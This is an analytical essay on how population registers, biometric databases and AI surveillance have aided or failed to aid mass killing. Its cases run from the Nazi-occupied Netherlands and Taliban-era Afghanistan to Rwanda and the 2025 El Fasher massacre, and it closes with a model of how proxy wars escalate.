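*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which officials used population data for serious human rights abuses, or tried to collect data that would have made abuse likely. Six are from the Holocaust, and the others are the removal of American Indians from their land, the internment of Japanese Americans, Stalin's forced migrations and the Rwandan genocide, whose organisers had a register that listed residents as Hutu or Tutsi.

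William Seltzer, a statistician, and Margo Anderson, a historian, point out that the danger depends on how detailed the data are. National totals are useful for propaganda but not for finding victims. Police can use counts for a village or a city block to decide where to search, and names with addresses to find particular people. In early 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. The army didn't need names, because it was ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry out of whole areas. In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson published evidence that the bureau had also given the Secret Service names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area in 1943.

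In the 1930s the chief statistician of the Netherlands, H. W. Methorst, was building a register that would follow every resident "from cradle to grave" and simplify the work of town halls. It gave the state everyone's name and current address. The German occupiers, who arrived in May 1940, needed to know which of these people had Jewish ancestry. In January 1941 they ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report, and 160,820 people did, according to *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006).

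Clerks copied the answers onto the cards in the population register, which put ancestry and address in the same file. The registration office then made card catalogues of Jews and gave one to the German agency that chose people for deportation. Towns also had to send lists to the German security police. From July 1942 the Germans ordered people to report for transport, and police could go to the addresses of those who stayed at home.

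Even a good list does not guarantee an arrest. In July 1942 the Paris police pulled about 27,400 cards for foreign and stateless Jews from a file based on a 1940 census, but they arrested only about 13,000 people in two days, partly because some policemen and the Resistance had warned families.

Seltzer and Anderson think career ambition and professional zeal mattered more than ideology to the officials who built these systems in most of the twentieth-century cases. Their examples include René Carmille, the head of French statistics, who proposed collecting new data that would have put Jews in more danger. His case is disputed, because he also worked for the Resistance and died at Dachau in 1945, and some accounts credit him with sabotaging the count of Jews.

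### Why more Jews died in the Netherlands

Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and France on the same day and began large deportations from all three in the summer of 1942, but the outcomes were very different. The figures in the table come from Griffioen and Zeller's *The Netherlands*, and other historians' estimates differ by only a few points.

| Country | Jews living there | Number who died | Death rate | Deported Jews arrested by the country's own police |
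|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 104,000 | 74% | One in four |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 25,000 | 38% | One in six |
| France | 320,000 | 80,000 | 25% | Two in three |

The historian Hans Blom put much of the blame for the high death rate among Jews in the Netherlands on the Dutch bureaucracy. The country had an almost complete population register and identity cards that were hard to forge, while Belgians and the French had a tradition of avoiding officials and their paperwork. Seltzer and Anderson add that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest this was because the refugees had avoided registration.

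Marnix Croes's results cast doubt on that last point. As far as he could tell, hardly anyone refused to register, and Jews of German nationality survived at about the same rate nationally as Dutch Jews. With Peter Tammes, he matched the wartime lists of 306 Dutch municipalities against a book listing the dead. Officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere, but survival varied widely. In Winschoten, 12 per cent of the 430 Jews survived, compared with 52 per cent of the 1,264 in Enschede. Enschede's Jewish leaders had urged people to hide, and a local pastor, Leendert Overduin, ran a network that found them hiding places. Survival also tended to be lower in towns where more of the police were pro-German.

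These results show that registration did not make people's deaths inevitable, but they don't show that it was harmless. A factor that is the same in every town cannot explain differences between towns, but it can still raise the risk in all of them.

Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller give most importance to how the Germans organised the deportations. In the Netherlands the German police ran them almost alone and relied on deception, handing out tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and then cancelling them. In Belgium the Germans began with violent raids, which frightened the remaining Jews into hiding. More than 90 per cent of Belgium's Jews were immigrants or refugees, many of whom had already fled persecution. In France the Vichy government at first helped with arrests, but from October 1942 refused to continue them on a large scale. Dutch networks for hiding people grew only in 1943, when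 most of the victims had already been deported.

If Dutch Jews had died at the Belgian rate, about 53,000 would have died instead of 104,000. Registration, deception, late resistance and the make-up of the Jewish population all contributed to the difference, and no historian has found a reliable way to separate their effects.

The register was least useful against people who had left home. At least 28,000 Jews hid, and the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. The hunters worked for rewards and often used informers. The register still let police check a suspicious identity card against the copy on file. Dutch resisters set fire to Amsterdam's registry in March 1943 to hinder these checks, and destroyed about 15 per cent of its records.

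### Afghanistan's databases after August 2021

A forged card does not help someone whose fingerprints are on file. American forces in Afghanistan began collecting biometrics, mainly fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, on a large scale in 2006. They used them to try to connect suspects to earlier attacks, for example through a fingerprint on a bomb. They also scanned Afghans who worked for them, to control who entered their bases. The Pentagon aimed to enrol 80 per cent of the population, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research institute in Washington. How close it came is not publicly known.

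The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six systems that foreign governments and donors had paid for or helped build.

| System | What it held | What the Taliban gained |
|---|---|---|
| National identity cards | Relatives, ethnicity, religion, profession and biometrics | The offices that ran it; how far they have used it is unclear |
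| US military database | Biometrics of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including workers on US-funded projects | Some handheld scanners, each able to store several thousand profiles |
| Afghan police database | Biometrics of soldiers, police and criminal suspects | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll | Addresses, relatives, character witnesses and biometrics | Disputed |
| Intelligence service payroll | Similar details of its staff | Unverified; a former official said they seized equipment |
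| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' addresses, families, cars and biometrics | Unverified; judges believe they have it |

The army and police payroll would have been especially useful for finding former soldiers. One former official told a journalist that the Taliban had it. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that, according to technical staff, the ministries lost access to it a week before Kabul fell. The staff believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country.

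A scanner checks a person's eyes and fingerprints against the profiles in its memory, or against a central database if it can connect. In November 2021 Taliban fighters detained a former military commander for 12 days and scanned him with one of the American devices. He said they threatened to kill him if it confirmed that he had been a soldier. It found no match, and they let him go. If the device held 5,000 of the 2.5 million American profiles, it held one in every 500 of them. A match would have been more likely for people who had worked nearby, because soldiers stored profiles of local workers on the devices.

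The judges' cases suggest more strongly that the Taliban used government data. One woman judge fled before the Taliban came to her house. They then went to her mother's home, whose address she said was only in the Supreme Court system. In Bamiyan, officials arrested a judge who was renewing his passport, and colleagues said his fingerprints had identified him. But a neighbour or former clerk could have supplied the mother's address, and Human Rights Watch heard the Bamiyan story through a chat group. *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, argued that the commander's release might mean somebody had kept the data from the Taliban.

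Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces between 15 August and 31 October 2021, but did not trace any of these cases to a database. Some checkpoints used lists of names and photographs, which need no biometrics. But journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters had scanned bus passengers' biometrics and executed those they identified as members of the security forces.

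In 2025 the British government revealed that an official had accidentally leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had asked to move to Britain. A review by Paul Rimmer, a retired intelligence official, concluded that being on the list was unlikely by itself to lead the Taliban to target someone, partly because the Taliban already had plenty of other information about former officials. This conclusion suited the government, which was closing an expensive relocation scheme, but it is consistent with the lack of any proven case of someone being targeted because of the leak.

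Some Afghans had protected themselves years earlier by hiding their jobs. A deputy commander in the armed forces registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five of the six judges Human Rights Watch interviewed had concealed their profession. This works only if nobody can compare the false occupation with the payroll.

### What AI adds

Computers could match a payroll against an identity register long before modern AI. AI helps most when records are messy, the evidence is a picture or a conversation, or the person has moved.

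Face recognition turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and looks for the most similar lists in a database. It can work at a distance, without the person's consent, and on old photographs taken for other purposes. In early 2025 the Taliban showed BBC reporters a control room that, according to the police, received pictures from 90,000 cameras in Kabul. The city had about 850 before the Taliban took over. The software could sort people by age, sex and whether they had a beard.

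American immigration officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify in 2025 to compare people's faces with about 200 million government images. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported testimony that the app had returned two different names for the same woman. In the Netherlands under Nazi occupation, such a tool could have identified a person in hiding who went out for bread, but it could also have sent police after the wrong person.

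Linking databases is the best documented way surveillance has been used against a whole group. In Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, police combined identity checks, phone data and reports from officials in one system. Leaked documents published in 2019 show that in one week of June 2017 the system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges, together about two-thirds of those flagged.

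Democracies can also reuse records collected for another purpose. In 2025 the US tax agency agreed to help immigration officers locate people for deportation. The officers asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million taxpayers and received about 47,000 before a judge halted the sharing that November. In February 2026 the tax agency admitted that it had wrongly disclosed data on thousands of people. The courts could intervene in this case, but a successor government that seized the same files by force would not be bound by them and could use the files to find people to kill.

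Monitoring private conversations used to require an enormous staff. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people and used even more informers to watch a population of 16 million. In 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. By July the unit had data there equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. One person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to hear it all, but speech recognition makes it searchable. The unit had also been training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations so officers could ask it about particular people. In September, after an internal review, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some services.

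AI also weakens the simplest protection, which is not to record dangerous facts. The Netherlands removed religion from its register soon after the war, and a French law of 1978 restricted the storage of data on race, religion or political opinion. Software can now guess many of these facts from names, friends, purchases and visits to a church or mosque. The guesses will often be wrong, but killers who would shoot people on an informer's word may still act on them.

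Access to these systems is also easier to lose than access to a card file. They need electricity, a network and skilled staff, and Microsoft could cut off a distant customer's access. In Afghanistan, the Taliban detained two senior employees of the company that maintained one of the systems, but the company still refused to help, according to a person familiar with the system. After a collapse, a militia may find a spreadsheet of names easier to use than the platform that produced it.

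### Selective and indiscriminate killing in Syria

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that armed groups kill indiscriminately when they lack information. Indiscriminate killing is a poor strategy, because people who will be shelled whether or not they cooperate have little reason to cooperate. If he is right, we should expect a government with better surveillance to kill more selectively.

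Anita Gohdes, also a political scientist, tested this in Syria, where the government controlled access to the internet and spied on people who used it. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) used software trained on hand-labelled examples to classify killings as targeted or untargeted from their descriptions. She then compared areas with different levels of internet access and found that a larger share of killings was targeted where people had more access. In preliminary results, Gohdes (2014) estimated that even in provinces with full access, only about one in four of the government's killings was targeted.

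Internet shutdowns have coincided with some of the worst violence. Anita Gohdes's study of Syria from March 2011 to September 2013, as summarised by the digital rights group EFF, found that killings by the state spiked just before and during nationwide blackouts. She compared average daily killings during each blackout with those in the weeks before and after it. In a CPH Tech Policy Brief on her 2023 book, she describes how Iranian security forces killed protesters during a shutdown of about a week in November 2019. Her worldwide comparison also found that nationwide disruptions were associated with more state repression. Iran's government cut off the internet again on 8 January 2026 while its forces were shooting protesters. It later acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted thousands more.

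The army's decision to attack probably caused much of both the blackout and the killing, so the link between them doesn't show that internet access saves lives. Areas without service were also often areas the army did not control, where it had few agents and used aircraft and artillery. Gohdes did find that online surveillance mattered less where the government had people on the ground, which fits the idea that surveillance replaces informers.

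A higher share of targeted killings also does not by itself show whether more people were killed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 killings in one province are targeted, while the share in another province is 25 per cent. The second province could have had 100 targeted killings out of 400, in which case surveillance might have replaced shelling. It could also have had 300 out of 1,200, in which case surveillance would have added 200 assassinations to the same amount of shelling.

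### Police face recognition and protest in China

If surveillance stops unrest early, a government may never use artillery. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that surveillance can do this. It combines nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. Local police bought more face-recognition software in the quarter after unrest.

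That makes a simple comparison misleading, because places with more AI also have more unrest. To get around this, the economists used the weather, which police cannot control. Some weather conditions make unrest more likely, especially on days when people are protesting elsewhere in the country. The economists tested whether similar weather produced less unrest in places whose police had already bought more AI.

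An increase in police AI of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between places, cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies had bought, so the result is less likely to simply reflect richer or better-run cities.

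The main estimate is not very precise, and in the simplest version it narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. News reports may also miss events in places where police have tightened control in other ways. However, the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. Beraja and colleagues say that AI is not the main reason for China's political stability.

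Police forces also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This matters to a ruler who is unsure his men will fire on a crowd, as East Germany's leaders were in Leipzig. If software identifies organisers beforehand, he may never have to give the order. That would avoid a massacre, but people may also lose their best chance of changing the government peacefully.

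### Rarer collapses, worse collapses

Surveillance could therefore make state collapse rarer but deadlier. The table shows how these effects might combine over a decade in an imaginary country. All the numbers are invented, but the fall in the risk of collapse from 10 to 7.5 per cent is based on the one-quarter reduction that the Chinese study found for unrest.

| Situation | Chance of collapse | Deaths if the state collapses | Deaths by repression if it survives | Expected deaths |
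|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little surveillance | 10% | 200,000 | 5,000 | 24,500 |
| Surveillance prevents some collapses | 7.5% | 200,000 | 5,000 | 19,625 |
| The same, but a successor uses the records | 7.5% | 300,000 | 5,000 | 27,125 |
| The same, but the surviving regime kills more | 7.5% | 200,000 | 15,000 | 28,875 |

With these numbers, if collapse became a quarter rarer, it would have to become about a third deadlier to cancel out the benefit. A smaller increase would be enough if the regime also became more violent. Nobody has measured any of these effects for a real country.

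The evidence that surveillance prevents collapse is especially thin. Beraja and colleagues studied local unrest, but states also fall because their armies lose or dissolve. The Stasi's surveillance did not save East Germany in 1989. Assad's government in Syria had several intelligence services and years of practice spying on its opponents, but rebels overthrew it in less than two weeks at the end of 2024 when its soldiers stopped fighting.

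Who gets the records then determines how they are used. East German citizens occupied Stasi offices in the winter of 1989–90, and a 1991 law let people read their own files. The country was joining a stable democracy with working courts, and no wave of killings followed. In Syria, families searched abandoned prisons and intelligence offices for papers about missing relatives. Prosecutors can also use records to convict the people who made them, and have used population data as evidence of past atrocities. In Afghanistan, however, the records went to the enemies of many of the people listed in them.

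Confidentiality laws offer weak protection at such a moment. Seltzer and Anderson note that the United States set aside its own census rules in both world wars, and an occupier can ignore them altogether. They describe a stronger safeguard used in a survey that collected sensitive information. Its organisers kept answers and names in separate files and stored the file linking them in a foreign country. A fragile state could do the same with its payroll, but its leaders would have to plan for their own fall while they still controlled the data.

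## How much technology a massacre needs

In 1994 the organisers of the Rwandan genocide killed at least half a million people in about 100 days, and most of their followers used machetes, clubs and other hand weapons. This is a serious objection to the idea that drones and surveillance make mass killing worse, since Rwanda had neither. Two later cases from Darfur, in western Sudan, help to test the objection. Government-backed militias with rifles began attacking Darfur's non-Arab communities in 2003, and a force that grew out of those militias attacked the same communities again in 2025 with drones, jammers and an earthen wall.

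### Rwanda, 1994

The killing in Rwanda began on the night of 6 April 1994, after someone shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane, and ended in July, when a rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, won the war. Alison Des Forges of Human Rights Watch estimated that at least 500,000 people died. The United Nations uses a figure of 800,000, and the Rwandan government uses one of over a million. The two lower figures work out to between 5,000 and 8,000 deaths a day.

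Rwandans carried identity cards that gave their ethnicity, a practice Belgian colonial officials started in the 1930s. During the 1994 genocide, soldiers and militiamen at roadblocks asked for the cards and killed most people whose card said Tutsi. In the countryside neighbours already knew who was Tutsi, so the cards mattered mainly for identifying travellers and strangers in towns. Local officials did much of the recruiting in person and could punish men who stayed at home. Des Forges found import licences for about 581,000 machetes between January 1993 and March 1994, roughly one for every third adult Hutu man, though farmers used them too.

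Guns played a larger part in the Rwandan genocide than its association with machetes suggests. In *Machetes and Firearms* (2006), Philip Verwimp analysed records of about 59,000 victims from the prefecture of Kibuye. Most were killed with machetes or clubs, but victims of the large massacres were more likely to have been shot. When thousands of Tutsi gathered in a church or stadium, they could hold off a crowd with stones until soldiers or police arrived with rifles and grenades.

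The most modern tool of the Rwandan genocide was a radio station, RTLM, whose broadcasters called Tutsi cockroaches and read out the names of people to hunt down. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the station drew in about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of the total. Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not others, regardless of how villagers felt about Tutsi, so he could compare how many people community courts later prosecuted from villages with and without reception. The station seems to have caused more militia violence in villages near those with reception than among its own listeners.

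The political scientist Scott Straus had already doubted that the station mattered much, in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). Most of the roughly 200 convicted killers he interviewed said officials, soldiers or neighbours had recruited them face to face, and the killing did not start earliest where reception was best. Gordon Danning (2018) later objected that Yanagizawa-Drott had measured who could receive the station, which is a poor guide to who listened. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate also relies on court records that imply about half a million perpetrators, more than twice the number that Kemp's figure of 3 per cent gives, so the records probably include many minor participants and some innocent people. Even if the estimate is right, nine in ten participants would have joined without the station.

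### Darfur from 2003

In April 2003 rebels from Darfur's non-Arab communities attacked the air base at El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur. Sudan's government responded by arming Arab militias, who became known as the Janjaweed. In a typical attack, a cargo plane dropped crude bombs on a village or helicopters fired on it. Militiamen with rifles then rode in on horses, camels and trucks, shot the village's men, raped women and burned the houses. According to UCDP's *Janjaweed*, Janjaweed headquarters issued a directive in August 2004 to "change the demography of Darfur and empty it of African tribes".

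Aircraft caused panic and made villages harder to defend, but the riflemen did most of the direct killing. They needed no records to identify victims, because most villages were largely of one ethnic group.

In *Patterns of mortality rates in Darfur conflict* (2010), Olivier Degomme and Debarati Guha-Sapir combined mortality surveys to estimate that there were about 300,000 excess deaths between March 2003 and December 2008, with a plausible range of 180,000 to 460,000. They attributed more than 80 per cent of these deaths to causes other than violence, mainly disease. That implies violence killed somewhat fewer than 60,000 people in nearly six years. Disease killed so many partly because over two million people had escaped the gunmen and reached crowded camps.

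Very few of those responsible faced a court. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for President Omar al-Bashir in 2009, but Sudan never handed him over. In 2013 his government reorganised the militias as the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The court convicted the Janjaweed commander Ali Kushayb on 6 October 2025, its first conviction for Darfur, less than three weeks before the RSF took El Fasher.

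### The siege of El Fasher

By 2024 El Fasher was the last city in Darfur that Sudan's army held. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, which analyses satellite images, found that the RSF burned at least 41 farming communities north and west of the city between March and June that year, as the siege began. Cultivated land near those communities shrank by 82 per cent, according to allAfrica's *RSF Razed North Darfur Farming Communities to Induce Famine*. Residents of the city eventually ate animal fodder and boiled hides.

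The earth wall came later. allAfrica's *RSF Erect 31 Km 'Kill Box' Berm in North Darfur* reports that the lab dated the RSF's first work on it to 9 May 2025 and had measured 31 kilometres by late August, most of it in a semicircle from west to north. Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher* adds that the army had begun the wall and the RSF completed it. Survivors described a trench about 2 metres wide and more than 2.5 metres deep. A starving person could hardly climb out of it quickly, and a vehicle could not cross it. The RSF then needed men mainly at the crossings and in patrols between them.

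The RSF also attacked places where people sheltered. On 19 September a drone hit the Al-Safiya mosque during dawn prayers and killed around 70 people, 11 of them children. In October artillery and drones struck a school building that housed displaced families and a communal kitchen, where survivors saw 30 to 50 bodies.

### The killing after the city fell

The fullest account comes from the UN's fact-finding mission for Sudan, whose report *Hallmarks of genocide in El Fasher* (2026) draws on interviews with 320 witnesses and victims and on 25 verified videos. On 24 October 2025 the army received orders to withdraw, and it left its headquarters the next day. RSF vehicles entered from several directions early on 26 October. Jamming equipment cut communication between the remaining defenders, and their resistance collapsed.

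RSF fighters then killed people in streets and homes, mostly with rifles and vehicle-mounted machine guns, and ran others over. They asked people their tribe, separated men from women and shot many of the men in groups, even those who said they were civilians. At the city's last working hospital they killed more than 460 people. At the university, a commander known as Abu Lulu told captives that he had meant to kill 2,000 people that day but had lost count. At a dormitory there, fighters fired heavy weapons into a crowd of 1,000 and killed around 500, according to UN Geneva (2026).

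Those who got out of the city had to cross the trench, where fighters shot people who could not climb out and executed the wounded. One survivor said only seven of the 63 people who left with him one night reached the town of Tawila. In July 2026 the mission went further than its first report, saying that the RSF had committed these crimes as part of an intentional policy amounting to genocide, according to FBC News' *mass killings, rapes, abductions, starvation by Sudan force amount to genocide* (2026).

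### Satellite images, witnesses and inference

The Yale lab looked for objects between 1.3 and 2 metres long that were not on the ground in earlier images, often beside reddish stains. It found 150 clusters of them in and around the city. By 28 November, 57 clusters had disappeared, and the lab had also seen at least 20 fires and newly dug earth. One cemetery gained about 90 graves in the weeks before the takeover but none in the month after it, according to Dabanga's *Yale lab 'confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher'*. This suggests that people in El Fasher could no longer bury their dead.

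An analyst can't tell from such images whether a body is a soldier's or a civilian's, or how many bodies lie in a pit. JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan's El-Fasher* notes that the lab said its images could not be used to estimate the death toll. Witnesses can describe the victims and what the killers told them, but the investigators met only people who had escaped. The images and the testimony agree on the main killing sites, including the trench, the hospital and Daraja Oula, the neighbourhood where most remaining civilians had taken refuge.

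The evidence that attackers used advanced technology to hunt people is weaker. Nathaniel Raymond, who runs the Yale lab, described this in ABC15's *Sudan's drone war* (2026). In his account, Chinese-made CH-95 or FH-95 drones flew about 150 miles from Nyala airport and circled over El Fasher. They collected communications data to locate people in hiding, and blocked calls for help and videos leaving the city. Small quadcopters launched from the earth wall then attacked people in shelters, mosques and kitchens.

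Other investigators support parts of this. The defence publisher Janes identified CH-95s in satellite images of Nyala, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Sudan's RSF operating drones from Darfur base, pictures show*. Amnesty International has found that the RSF used FH-95s, which Chinese state media describe as electronic-warfare aircraft, and the UN mission confirmed the jamming and the strikes on shelters. But jamming doesn't locate anyone. To find a person by phone, the RSF would have had to pick up the signal and trace its source, and a photograph of a parked drone can't show whether it jams signals or traces them. Raymond's claim that the RSF located people this way is a plausible inference, and he may have evidence he has not published.

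Phone tracking may not have mattered much in the final days. The defenders had left, most civilians had crowded into one neighbourhood, and fighters could search it street by street. On 27 October the lab saw RSF vehicles blocking side streets there, a formation that fits a house-to-house search. Phone tracking would have been more useful during the siege, for choosing which shelter to bomb.

### How many people died

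| Who counted | What they counted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED | Incidents in and around El Fasher in October 2025 | 2,176 |
| UN Human Rights Office | Killings it documented in the first three days | More than 6,000 |
| Yale's lab | Killings during and after the takeover, to the end of December | At least 60,000 |
| Uppsala | The same killings, using Yale's work | 60,000, with a high estimate of 75,000 |

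ACLED's figure comes from Anews' *Sudan war civilian deaths hit new high* (2025), published within days of the massacre. The UN office assessed that at least 4,400 people died inside the city and more than 1,600 on the way out, and said the full toll was "undoubtedly significantly higher".

The counting rules explain much of the gap. ACLED counts a death only if it can link it to a specific incident, and takes the most conservative number when sources disagree. Uppsala also accepts a total for a whole area and period. Paola Vesco and four colleagues explain these differences in allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026), and their model gives a 90 per cent chance that between 73,000 and 90,000 people died violently in all of Sudan in 2025. But they built the model by surveying Uppsala's coders, so it does little to check the Yale estimate that Uppsala relied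 on.

Population figures are roughly consistent with Yale's estimate. About 260,000 people were in El Fasher before the assault, and around 100,000 fled. The World Food Programme thought that 70,000 to 100,000 might still be trapped inside, which leaves 60,000 to 90,000 unaccounted for. But a 10% error in the initial population figure would change the result by 26,000, and some of the missing are prisoners or escaped without being registered. A year later the lab still counted 70,000 people as missing, according to Savage Minds' *El Fasher One Year Later*.

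Some reporting also confuses the figures. Martin and Akinwotu (2026) reported in *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II* that, according to the UN, more than 60,000 people died in a few days. The UN had documented about a tenth of that number, and Yale's estimate covers two months.

The size of the worldwide rise in deaths from one-sided violence in 2025 depends on one laboratory's estimate for one city, El Fasher. Uppsala's total rose from roughly 15,000 in 2024 to about 76,500 in 2025, but without El Fasher the 2025 total would have been about 16,500. If Uppsala had counted only the 6,000 deaths that the UN documented there, the rise would have been about 50 per cent instead of more than 400, though the UN office itself considers 6,000 far too low.

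### What technology added

| | Rwanda, 1994 | Darfur, 2003–08 | El Fasher, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent deaths | 500,000 to 800,000 or more | Somewhat under 60,000 | 6,000 documented, about 60,000 estimated |
| Time taken | About 100 days | Nearly six years, with most in the first two | Three days for the documented deaths, about two months for the estimate |
| Main weapons | Machetes and clubs, with guns against large groups | Rifles, after bombing | Rifles and machine guns, after shelling and drone strikes |
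| How killers found victims | Neighbours, officials, identity cards, radio | Attacks on whole villages | Checkpoints, house searches, possibly phone signals |
| What stopped people leaving | Roadblocks | Little, once they were clear of the village | Trench, earth wall and patrols |

Drones directly killed a small share of the victims in El Fasher. The strikes that investigators have described in detail killed dozens of people each, while fighters on the ground killed thousands in three days. Drones have caused most of the recorded civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, a year without a massacre on that scale.

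The wall probably added more. In April 2025, a month before the RSF began building its section of the wall, it attacked the Zamzam displacement camp just outside the city and killed over 1,000 people in four days. MSF (2025), the medical charity, reported that the camp held an estimated 500,000 people, so about 0.2 per cent of them died. The UN's minimum count of deaths in El Fasher was about 2.3 per cent of the population, more than ten times that share. Most of Zamzam's people could still flee, some of them into El Fasher. The comparison is imperfect because El Fasher's defenders had gone by October and its people were weaker from hunger, though the hunger was also a result of the encirclement. An earth wall needs only diggers, which any army could have used a century ago.

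Jamming hastened the defence's collapse and helped hide what followed. With ordinary networks down, residents could reach the outside world only through Starlink satellite terminals that the RSF controlled. The RSF then burned and buried bodies for weeks. Yet its fighters also filmed themselves shooting captives and posted the videos, which suggests they did not expect to face trial. The Centre for Information Resilience's *El Fasher A Timeline of Violence Following the RSF Takeover* (2026) reconstructs the three days by cross-checking such footage.

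The UN mission thinks the crimes became so extreme "because of impunity". Thousands had died by 29 October, when the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, first ordered his men not to harm civilians and promised investigations. The RSF arrested Abu Lulu when videos of him spread, but has reported no trial.

The killing also took organisation and outside help. Survivors identified commanders who ordered killings, and allied militias operated under the same command. allAfrica's *Drone Warfare and External Networks Are Fueling Sudan's War Crimes* reports that the UN mission later found that between 350 and 2,000 Colombian contractors had come to Sudan to operate drones and train RSF fighters, including for the El Fasher assault. The mission traced the supply network partly to people and companies in the United Arab Emirates, which rejects the allegations.

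The organisers of the Rwandan genocide had a working government that reached every hill, and they used it to recruit hundreds of thousands of people. The RSF, which had no such government in El Fasher, relied on an existing army it could move by truck and on the population being trapped. Technology seems to have replaced some of the local cooperation that the Rwandan killers needed, though an army besieging a hostile city has never needed much of that cooperation.

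### Warnings before and during the killing

Few massacres have had so much warning. The UN Security Council demanded an end to the siege in June 2024. The Yale lab published its measurements of the wall in August 2025 and warned in September that civilians had "no safety in staying and no possibility of escape", as allAfrica's *No Safety or Escape for Civilians in North Darfur* (2025) reported. After the mosque strike, the lab counted 43 drones at Nyala. On 27 October it published images taken that day that appeared to show bodies, according to Sudan Tribune's *Yale report points to ethnic cleansing, war crimes in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025), but the killing continued.

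By then only a nearby armed force or a government with influence over the RSF could have stopped it. The army was leaving, and the city had no peacekeepers. Vesco and colleagues argue that pressure on the UAE could have reduced the flow of weapons earlier, and that Western officials dismissed reports of rising deaths as uncertain because they valued their ties with Abu Dhabi. The pictures may still help prosecutors because they show bodies that the RSF later removed. They also contradict the RSF's claim that normal life has returned. In September 2026 the lab saw no activity in eight of the city's nine main markets.

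In July 2026 the UN investigators warned that El Obeid, which the RSF was attacking with drones, could be next. The army still held the city in November, when Amnesty International repeated the call for a protection force in *Devastating RSF Drone Strikes On Civilians in El Obeid Should Be Investigated*.

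## How local wars can draw in nuclear powers

At least six outside states have supplied the two sides in Sudan's war, and Sudan has offered Russia a naval base on the Red Sea, where American warships also operate. Neither navy has much reason to attack the other there. But if a local war ever drew nuclear-armed great powers into a war with each other, that war could kill far more people than all the massacres in Darfur.

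In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that research on AI and war has focused on direct clashes between great powers and neglected the smaller wars that might lead to them. They also examine terrorism and loss of human control over AI, but consider the evidence strongest for escalation between great powers.

### A four-step model of escalation

Kempkey and her co-authors break the path from a small war to a great-power war into four steps and multiply them:

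Great-power wars per year = smaller wars per year × share with great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × share of those that nobody defuses

The first factor counts only wars that might interest a great power because of their location, resources, alliances or old rivalries. Great powers count as involved when they send weapons, advisers or troops to opposing sides. Escalation means pressure towards direct fighting between them, for example after one accidentally kills the other's advisers. The last factor is one minus the success rate of de-escalation, which includes negotiations, emergency phone lines and mutual restraint. The product is a yearly rate, because the calculation starts from a number of wars per year, though the paper describes it as a probability.

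The researchers put no numbers into the formula. The table uses invented ones.

| Factor | Starting value | After modest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller wars per year that could attract great powers | 20 | 25 |
| Share with great powers on opposing sides | 20% | 25% |
| Share of those that escalate | 4% | 5% |
| Share of those that nobody defuses | 5% | 10% |
| Great-power wars per year | 0.008 | 0.031 |

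The rate of great-power wars nearly quadruples, from one in 125 years to one in 32. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such war rises from 33 to 79 per cent. The last factor, diplomacy, contributes most to the increase, because diplomats who succeed 90 per cent of the time fail twice as often as those who succeed 95 per cent of the time.

It is hard to find real figures for how often local wars lead great powers to fight each other. Kempkey and colleagues cite the political scientist Paul Huth, who studied 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. In 41 per cent of them, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating. Such failures are much more common than fighting between two great powers.

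The factors may also move in opposite directions. Starting in 2014, Russia fought in eastern Ukraine through proxies (local forces backed by an outside power), partly so it could deny its role. Tension with NATO rose far more after Russia invaded openly in February 2022. If great powers try harder to hide their involvement as it grows, more involvement could come with less escalation, and multiplying the factors as if they were independent would exaggerate the risk.

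### Why Cold War proxy wars stayed limited

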